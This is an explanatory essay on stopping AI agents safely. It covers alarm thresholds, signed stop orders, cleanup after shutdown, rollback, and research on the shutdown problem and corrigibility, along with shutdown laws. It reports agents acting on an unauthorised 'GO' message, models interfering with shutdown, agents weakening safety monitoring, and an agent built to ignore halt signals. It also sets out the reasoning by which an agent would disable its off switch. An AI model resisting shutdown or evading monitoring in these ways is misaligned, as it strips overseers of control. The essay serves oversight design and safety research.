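An automatic system could pause the agent first and let people decide afterwards. Suppose a monitor takes one minute to detect a problem and the pause takes five seconds. An agent that acts once per second would take 65 actions before it stopped, or 1,865 if it kept running while staff took 30 minutes to decide.

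The objection is that many alarms will be false. If 100 in a million agent runs were dangerous, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. If staff spent half an hour on each, they would need about 5,000 hours, and they would soon expect the next alarm to be false too.

Whether to stop the agent depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss from ignoring a real danger and C the cost of stopping for nothing, a stop is worthwhile when

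p × L > (1 − p) × C

or when p is greater than C/(C + L). Suppose L is $1 million. If ending a run wrongly costs $10,000, an alarm should have about a 1% chance of being real before it ends the run. The alarms in the example fall just short of that. If a pause costs $500, a chance of 0.05% is enough, and the alarms easily justify it. In reality nobody knows L this precisely, and for the worst accidents it may be far higher.

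Automatic pauses would take up little of the agents' time. If each run lasts ten hours, pausing every falsely flagged run for half an hour uses 0.05% of all the agents' working time. Staff time is the larger expense. A pause can do much more harm when an agent is in the middle of changing a live service, so a company needs to know which tasks it can interrupt safely.

This favours a different response for each kind of signal. The pipeline agent could be stopped at once if it contacts a forbidden destination, uses a decoy password or tries to change the stop path. An alert from a monitoring model could pause it until a person decides what to do. An unusual bill might only trigger a message to staff. Loss of the monitoring feed should also stop the agent, because staff could not otherwise tell a broken monitor from one that has detected nothing. *Safe AI Evaluation* similarly recommends stopping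 a test, without waiting for several supervisors to agree, when evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately or when it could affect real systems.

A test inside secure containment can have a higher threshold for stopping, because evaluators may want to see what an agent does after it breaks one rule. But evaluators can be wrong about containment, as OpenAI was in the July case, and that mistake makes every later alert look less serious.

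People should be able to stop the agent even when no automatic signal has tripped. Salem's operators shut their reactor down manually when its breakers failed to open automatically. SANS recommends authorizing named people in advance to shut an agent down, so they don't have to find a manager during an attack. Combining signals can reduce both missed and spurious trips, as two-out-of-four voting does in a reactor, but only if the signals fail for different reasons. Two monitoring models that read the same transcript may be more likely to share a blind spot than a monitoring model and a network filter.

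### Checking who ordered the stop

A switch that is easy to trip is also easy to misuse. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and *The Law of Stop* notes that a needless stop can injure riders. A false stop order to an AI agent could come from anywhere in the world. A competitor or a criminal could use one to shut down a company's services, or to disable a security agent just before an attack.

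*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes an agent that deleted its files and shut itself down on a stranger's order. It had no reliable way to tell its owner's messages from the stranger's, so its willingness to be corrected became a weakness.

A stop order therefore needs authentication, which is proof of who sent it. The sender can sign the order with a secret key, and a program outside the model can check the signature before acting, so the model doesn't need to judge whether the message sounds convincing. The order should name the agent and include a time or a number that is valid only once. Otherwise someone could record a genuine order and send it again.

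The stranger's order is another reason to give a switch holder only the right to stop the agent. If the order could only have paused the agent, its files and privileges would have been safe. Deleting data, transferring an account and restarting the agent are separate powers and need separate approval.

Orders to continue need at least as much checking as orders to stop. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. The agents had also developed their own messages for asking others to hold or stop, but some agents ignored them. Neither kind of message carried any authority from the people running the test.

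Under strict authentication, an employee who has lost a security key may be unable to stop a real attack. A company can reduce this risk by making short pauses easier to order than long ones. For example, any engineer on duty could pause the agent for 15 minutes, but a longer stop would require a security key. Someone who stole an engineer's account could then interrupt the agent briefly, but a limit on repeated pauses would keep them from shutting it down indefinitely.

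## What keeps running after the agent is stopped?

A reactor keeps producing heat after its control rods have stopped the chain reaction. Similarly, an AI agent can leave work running after its own loop has ended. In both cases, further steps are needed to reach a safe state.

### Decay heat and Fukushima

A coal or gas plant stops producing heat when the fire goes out, but a reactor's decay heat fades slowly. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown. This may fall to about 20 megawatts within an hour and 10 within a day. Even 10 megawatts is enough to boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. The decline then slows, and the heat can remain significant for months.

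At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, three of the six reactors were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered a shutdown of all three. Every control rod went in, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the plant's operator. The earthquake cut the outside power supply, but emergency diesel generators started automatically and cooling continued.

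The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes how three reactors then lost their cooling. The plant's seawalls could hold back a tsunami of 5.5 metres. They stopped the first wave, about 40 minutes after the earthquake, but the second reached 14 to 15 metres and knocked out generators and the seawater pumps that the cooling systems relied on. The three reactors also had backup cooling that ran on their own steam, but designers had planned for it to last only hours without help. The fuel in all three melted, and authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

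The IAEA lists three basic safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. At Fukushima Daiichi, the control rods stopped the chain reaction, but the plant lost the other two functions. The 2014 definition of *safe shutdown* in Electropedia, an international engineering vocabulary, requires all three "in the long term". The Japanese authorities and TEPCO did not announce a "cold shutdown state" until December 2011, nine months after the rods went in, and they used a definition written for that plant.

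### What an agent leaves behind

An agent's safe state also has several parts. Its loop must have ended, with nothing left to restart it. Any work it started must have finished, or someone must have cancelled it or taken it over. The data and permissions it held must not be spreading. Shutting down the agent's machine may achieve only the first.

| What remains | Can the operator still stop it? | Can anyone reverse the effects? |
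|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Yes, if staff can find them | There are none until the job runs |
| Sub-agents and other programs | Yes, on machines the operator controls | Depends on what they have done |
| Half-finished transactions | Yes | Often, with a record of the earlier state |
| Changes to other organisations' systems | No, they have already happened | Perhaps, with those organisations' help |
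| Messages already sent | No | No, though a correction can follow |
| Copies of the weights held by others | No | No |

People and services that depend on the agent are a different problem, because they need a replacement.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, because the agent can cancel it for a fee, which leaves an acceptable state but not the original one. Settling a payment and deleting data that has no backup are irreversible.

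Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly reversing a change. There must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They judged 31 of the 203 tools that do more than read to be exactly reversible and put 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, left 75 unchanged and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

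Few systems are ready to undo an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, finds that rollback is the rarest capability. Correcting the agent's memory is easier than undoing a payment or deletion, which even fewer systems can do. An agent's software has to record what each action affects at the time, because staff may not be able to work this out later.

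### Coordinated shutdown

Operators can cancel only the work they can find. In a bug report titled *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes a command that kept running after the user pressed stop. The command no longer appeared under Cursor in the computer's list of programs, so anyone who looked only for Cursor's programs would have missed it.

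*Safe AI Evaluation*, published in November 2026 by Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a coordinated shutdown that depends on records made in advance:

1. While the agent works, its environment records every task it starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions each task uses. The agent can't edit these records.
2. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller uses the records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work.
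3. An independent verifier checks that the work and the access have really ended. Neither the agent nor the shutdown software can change the verifier's criteria or evidence.
4. Before a restart, people check the configuration and any saved data that the agent will use again.

The verifier has to check schedules as well as running programs, because a monthly job looks inactive on most days. If the danger is urgent, Lu recommends stopping first and verifying afterwards. Incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so the shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

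Sometimes the order of the steps matters. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller must disable that task before stopping the agent. This conflicts with fail-safe design, in which a power cut or an expired lease can stop the agent without warning, leaving no time to disable the task. A company could avoid this by giving scheduled jobs their own leases, so that they lapse too.

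Lu's proposal is for tests of AI systems, where one organisation can control the whole environment, and it includes no trial of the method. A deployed agent may start work on other companies' systems, which may not keep such records.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach similar requirements by a different route. They apply hazard analysis, as used in aviation and nuclear power, to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. One of their eight hazards is a deployment with dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. They set three constraints:

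- The company must not create such dependencies at any point during operation.
- If one appears, the company must detect it and restore the ability to shut down before the agent continues any work that affects safety.
- If the dependency has already caused losses, the company must stop or isolate the agent another way, such as by cutting its network connection. It must then repair the damage and remove the dependency before redeploying the agent.

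The second constraint is demanding because it makes losing the off switch a reason to pause the agent, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If an agent has used excessive permissions, another constraint requires the company to revoke any credentials derived from them, remove accounts the agent created and restore the settings it changed.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used an AI model to help generate about 250 scenarios, which they reduced to around 30 types. Their analysis shows ways a shutdown could fail, but not how often each would happen.

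### Halting a database move halfway

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer accounts to a new database in 100 batches of 10,000. For each batch, it locks the accounts against changes, copies them and deletes the originals. It then updates the directory that the company's software uses to find each account and unlocks the accounts. Each batch takes two minutes. The agent emails customers after each batch, and it has scheduled a job to delete the old database at midnight, when it expects to have finished. Partway through batch 41, someone orders a stop.

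If the agent stops after deleting the originals but before updating the directory, the company's software will look up 10,000 customers in the wrong database, and their accounts will stay locked. Carlucci and colleagues include both problems in their scenarios: an interruption between the destructive and constructive parts of a task, and a halted program that still holds locks. A database can usually cancel an unfinished transaction by itself, but this batch involves two databases.

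The table compares three ways to stop, assuming that the agent takes one action per second and that a backup needs ten minutes to get ready.

| | Immediate stop | Stop at the next checkpoint | Handover to a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the agent keeps running | 5 seconds | Up to 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Further actions | 5 | Up to 120 | 600 |
| State of the move | Batch 41 half-finished | 41 batches moved, 59 not | The backup continues it |
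| Main weakness | Staff must repair the batch | The agent may do more harm first | The company must have prepared a backup |

A checkpoint stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation, since a faulty agent might never reach the checkpoint. A timer outside the agent's reach can force a stop after two minutes.

The company could also go back to the previous checkpoint. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of rollback, in which the system returns to an earlier state and runs a compensating action for each change already made. Here, that would mean copying batch 41 back to the old database. The paper calls rollback the most demanding kind of interruption for the software that runs the agent.

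Carlucci and colleagues mention handing over to a weaker but trusted model or to a process led by people. The backup needs its own credentials, and it should compare the two databases itself, because the agent's progress report may be wrong. If the backup is a simple program that can finish or reverse one batch, it can be kept ready throughout the move. The company can then stop the agent immediately and leave the repair to the program.

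Without such a program, the choice depends on how much harm the agent is doing. If h is the expected loss per minute while it runs, T the minutes until the checkpoint and R the extra cost of repairing a half-finished batch, an immediate stop is better when

h × T > R

If an immediate stop would lead to $20,000 in repairs and the average wait for a safe stopping point is one minute, stopping immediately is worth the cost only if the agent is causing losses of more than $20,000 a minute. An agent that is putting postcodes in the wrong column can probably finish the batch. But if it is sending customer records to an unknown server, the company should stop it at once, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

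However the company stops the agent, it must also deal with the midnight job. If staff forget the job, it will delete about 590,000 accounts that the agent never moved.

Restoring a backup from before the move would bring back every account but erase any changes customers had made since. If one customer in 1,000 updates an account each hour, about 1,300 updates would be lost after 80 minutes. In small tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi likewise found that restoring the original file erased another person's later edits. A program that merged the versions kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

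The company may not need to undo all 40 finished batches. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the most efficient rollback goes back to just before the earliest action that has to change. If the agent's mistake began in batch 30, the first 29 can stay. In tests with simulated tools, this method matched the quality of a complete restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. Those tests covered users changing their instructions, not emergencies. A rollback also can't recall the 400,000 emails the agent has already sent.

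### Copies of the weights

Stopping one agent is easier than stopping every copy of its model. A model's weights are a file, and any copy can run with a different harness on someone else's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and each person who runs it controls only their own copy. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run them independently. The original developer can refuse requests to its own servers, but this doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

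Stopping one copy of the agent has no effect on the others. If 500 copies are running and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each, an average of five will keep running. Any of these can be copied again, whereas a reactor's fuel can't be duplicated.

A copy of the weights, however, lacks the original agent's credentials, task and records unless someone has copied those too. The company in the database example can therefore protect its customers by cutting off its own agent, even if the same model is running elsewhere. To stop the other copies, governments or companies would have to remove something each one needs, such as power, a network connection or a licence for its chips.

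### When an agent does have a safe state

Ee and colleagues list having a safe state as one way reactors differ from AI, but that state depends on continued cooling. The IADC Lexicon's definition of *Safe State*, used in the drilling industry, includes states that exist only as long as someone or something keeps controlling the process. An agent's work can be in this kind of safe state once a reliable backup has taken over.

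Some agents have a simpler safe state. Zhai and colleagues' analysis implies that stopping an agent leaves no irreversible effects if the agent has only read data or made changes that the operator can reverse exactly. For example, if a coding agent works on a separate copy of a program and cannot release it, the operator can stop the agent and delete the copy.

Read-only access can still cause harm, because a request to a website can carry private data out. Waghmare and Sufi checked approval rules against recordings of 29 successful attacks on an AI agent. One rule required approval only for changes, and it covered the harmful action in 18 of the attacks. Another rule also treated web requests as possible leaks, and it covered all 29 while adding only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The researchers did not test whether approval would have prevented the attacks.

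Companies can give more agents a safe state by delaying irreversible actions. They could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or keep deleted records for 30 days. If the agent in the database example had left the originals in place until a person approved their deletion, an immediate stop would not have put any accounts at risk.

Other agents do work that can't pause. If an agent balances a power grid or controls a patient's medication, stopping it without a replacement could be as dangerous as letting it run. Its operator needs a working backup before giving the agent the job.

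## Would an agent leave alone a switch it could reach?

A reactor core doesn't act to block its control rods, but an AI agent that can reach its off switch might interfere with it. Whether it does depends on how its goals and training lead it to respond to a shutdown. Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that would leave the switch alone. Each works in a simple model but has known weaknesses. In this research, saying an agent "wants" something means only that it acts as though it does.

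### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

Suppose an agent is moving a database, and finishing the job is worth 10 points to it. There is a 30% chance that someone will stop it first, so leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 7. If disabling the switch takes 1 point off its score, the agent can get 9 by doing so. It would prefer the 9 even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same steps, such as staying on.

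Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals. Staying on may help with one of them, but if the agent also gives weight to what people want, it has a reason not to resist when they try to switch it off. The argument that an agent would resist shutdown therefore needs assumptions about which goals the agent has and how it balances them.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that staying on is the best choice under most goals. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Some of these goals may make shutdown the best choice in a new situation. For each one, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training just as well. A patient agent with this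 new goal will stay on. If there are nine such states, shutdown is the best choice under at most one goal in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, because training also shapes behaviour in situations an agent hasn't met. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that we can tell little about how an agent will behave from what most rearrangements of its values would lead to.

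These objections are to the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. A company has to worry about much smaller harms, such as losing a database to an agent with one narrow goal and no training in how to treat a stop order. In experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

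### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that gains by leaving its switch alone. Its goal is to do what a person values, but it is unsure what that is. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance of costing them 20. The agent's choices are then worth:

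- **Acting at once:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7
- **Turning itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to a person who never errs:** 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. This agent therefore treats being switched off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. A lightning strike would also stop the agent, but would not be evidence of what the person values.

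People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly in a share e of cases, they block some good actions and allow some harmful ones. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

which falls below 7 once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Beyond that point the agent does better by bypassing the switch, even though its only aim is to help.

The threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the agent acts once the error rate e exceeds about 2%.

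| Share of wrong decisions | Deferring, with a 10% chance of harm (acting is worth 7) | Deferring, with a 1% chance of harm (acting is worth 9.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 7.9 |

An agent that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses if the person makes any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people reason imperfectly, an agent will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they value. Ignoring the person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

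Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from, and an agent that maintains infrastructure has a great many.

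The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the person values only from their decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn the person's values from that source and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

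Uncertainty doesn't help either if the agent is unsure only about how to achieve its goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and willing to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Agents that learn from being interrupted

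An agent that people interrupt repeatedly during training may learn to avoid the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

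Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The learning program then processes the stop as if the robot had chosen it. Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

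Q-learning: r + γ × (Q for the best action in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q for the action actually taken in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing in itself, and the task ends after the box comes in. Q-learning's estimate for going outside is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its target always uses the best next action, carrying the box (worth 1), even when a person made the robot stop. Sarsa's target includes the forced stops, which earn nothing and make up half the cases, so its estimate settles at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and the Sarsa robot learns to stay inside.

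Sarsa needs a small correction. After an interruption, it must update its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa both learn to behave as though nobody will interrupt them again.

The proofs require that the button sometimes have no effect during training, because constant interruptions could keep an agent from exploring enough to learn its task. For the most general agent in the paper, the chance that a press works at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is still only about 93% after a million steps and much less reliable than a scram.

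Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether this property can hold for policy-search methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. A language model could also get information about its off switch from a company's documentation before anyone had used the switch, and keeping interruptions out of its training rewards wouldn't prevent this.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Such an agent must at least tolerate being altered or turned off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes itself or creates other agents.

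An agent could be rewarded for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its work if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7 points if it leaves the button alone, so it would give up 1 point to block the button and score 9. If shutting down earns 16, the agent does best by getting the button pressed. If it can't press the button itself, it might do something harmful so that its programmers will. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the agent expects a different score from its work.

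Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed keeping an agent indifferent to whether people stop it. He imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of trouble. The system might respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, unless it didn't care about the outcome. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score is

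- U_N, its score for normal work, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, its score for shutting down plus a correction, if somebody does

where f = E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed], and E means the expected value given what the agent has done so far. The correction makes the two cases equally good on average, so the agent won't pay anything to change the chance of a press.

The method still fails in two ways. First, it can give the agent a reason to have its own shutdown button pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and none for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 points when the arm presses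 the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected score from 5 to 10.

The other failure concerns sub-agents, the programs that the agent creates. Soares and colleagues prove that the indifferent agent wouldn't make even the smallest sacrifice to have them obey a shutdown order, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses by being unable to shut down fully. An infrastructure agent of this kind might stop on command but leave 50 sub-agents running, because writing them without a stop function was slightly quicker.

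Penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button doesn't solve the problem, because the agent still has a reason to search for methods the penalties don't cover. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no known solution met all their requirements.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard. The first is that, under conditions that look mild, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. The second suggests that useful agents will often have such preferences. The third concerns how much a patient agent will give up to act on them.

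In Thornley's example, an agent discovers up to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each length has six possible outcomes, so there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with five facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with five. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short-run outcome and at most one long-run outcome, which makes at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it stops.

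Patience makes this worse. An agent that will give up some progress now for more later may also give up progress to control the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. But an agent with no patience would be useless for almost any task.

Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. As in the off-switch game, a person's request also carries information, because an emphatic order to stop suggests that carrying on would do harm. An agent that cares about this may prefer to shut down once someone has asked, whatever it preferred before. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering with the button, but he doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough.

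Thornley's own solution drops the condition that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be stopped at noon or at six, and can finish 10 tasks by noon and 20 by six. Disabling the switch would guarantee that it runs until six, but would take as long as one task.

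| | Stopped at noon | Stopped at six | Expected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 19 | 19 |

An ordinary agent compares 15 for leaving the switch alone with 19 for disabling it, so it disables the switch. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each stopping time is and compares the two options separately for each time, 10 with 9 and 20 with 19. Disabling the switch is worse in both comparisons, so the agent leaves it alone.

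Thorstad's main objection is that ignoring the stopping time can make an agent much less useful. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way to collect coins in simple grid games, where an agent could extend the game by moving onto a button. In Thorstad's example, an ordinary agent extends the game from two steps to five and collects both coins. The specially trained agent extends the game only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. An agent like this working for a company might be as likely to stop a job after an hour as to finish it.

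Another objection is that the agent's preferences might not stay incomplete. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences tend to change or bind themselves in ways that complete those preferences, which could bring back a preference about shutdown. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against a related objection, that such agents make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.

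### Giving the agent its own off button

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers making shutdown the agent's main goal. Useful work would be a secondary goal, which the agent would pursue if it couldn't reach the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argued earlier that such a goal would act as a tripwire, because an agent capable of escaping human control would shut down instead of harming people.

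Conitzer places the agent inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the button just outside it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also offer an easy way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access would use it to turn itself off. To catch an agent that could manipulate people, the designers could offer puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone.

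Conitzer shows that this would prevent people from ever creating a dangerous AI system if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. People test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

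He considers these assumptions strong and gives reasons why they might fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability. The agent may delay, perhaps because its earlier training taught it to complete every objective, including the secondary one. It might also choose a destructive way to shut down, or help other AI systems do so first. A company whose agent keeps reaching the button and shutting down may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent. If the agent took years to find a way out, people might depend on its work by then.

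Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that wants to be shut down may do harm to get people to shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, because an agent that can reach its own shutdown button can press it. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that shuts itself down instead of working is fairly safe, though not very useful.

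This is especially difficult for an agent that maintains infrastructure. It needs internet access, powerful credentials and skill with other people's software to do its ordinary job, and those same abilities should open the inner sandbox. The designers would have to set the tripwire above that level of ability, where it couldn't stop the agent from deleting a database with its normal permissions.

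### What developers tell their models

Developers now include rules about shutdown in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in a task, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models not to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

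In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it is unsure what people value, and it stops deferring when it becomes confident enough. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to its rule even if Claude is confident in its own judgement. If training achieved this, the 18% threshold would no longer apply.

These documents state what developers intend, but training may not fully achieve it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. An agent may also break such a rule unintentionally if it doesn't recognise that a file or account it is changing is part of the shutdown system.

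### Separation or disposition?

If a shutdown system were perfectly separated from the agent, the agent's disposition wouldn't matter. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people can turn it off and no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what those people want.

The opposing view is that separation won't last against a capable agent that wants to defeat it. In an online post also titled *The shutdown problem*, Thornley calls it "both difficult and costly" to ensure that agents never have the means to resist, because much of their value comes from their tools and knowledge of the world. Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with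 the heating coil.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent would disable its switch if it could, and a 10% chance that a gap in the separation lets it. If these were independent, the switch would fail in this way 0.5% of the time. But an agent disposed to resist would look for gaps. If searching raises its chance of finding one to 60%, the risk becomes 3%. Separation then removes less than half of the original 5% risk, and most of the protection comes from the agent being unlikely to disable the switch in the first place. This calculation is weak because nobody knows how to measure the 5% for a real agent.

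An agent's disposition can also change after training, because an attacker who takes over the agent can give it new instructions. Lee and colleagues built an agent like this for their tests, with starting instructions to ignore any halt signal. A separate switch would still work against it.

A corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown, helps keep the shutdown system out of its own reach. Permissions grow over time, and the agent that maintains a system may be the first to discover a new way to reach the shutdown system. A corrigible agent would report this, while one that wanted to avoid shutdown would have a reason to keep quiet.

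A company running an agent today should therefore build the shutdown system as if the agent will attack it, because the company can check the agent's permissions more reliably than its goals. It should also treat any attempt to interfere with the system, even a failed one, as a reason to withdraw the model, since closing the gap the agent found would not remove its reason to look for another.

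## Who holds the switch, and does any law require it to be independent?

US nuclear rules require a reactor's protection system to be separate from its control system. The main AI laws and bills require at most that someone can stop an AI system. They don't require that the system be unable to interfere with the shutdown, or specify who should hold the switch. The developer, the customer, the cloud provider and the state can each stop part of an agent, and each may have reasons to act too late or when it shouldn't.

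### What existing laws require

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez of Bar-Ilan University, surveys forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding power or duty to stop something, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four suspend a service or end a licence. For example, a California law requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content.

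In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might receive a request it cannot carry out. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. It also lets the authorities demand a suspension.

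California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Neither law lets officials stop the model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, both laws place duties only on developers, so the cloud provider whose machines an agent uses has no duties under them.

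### The EU's stop button

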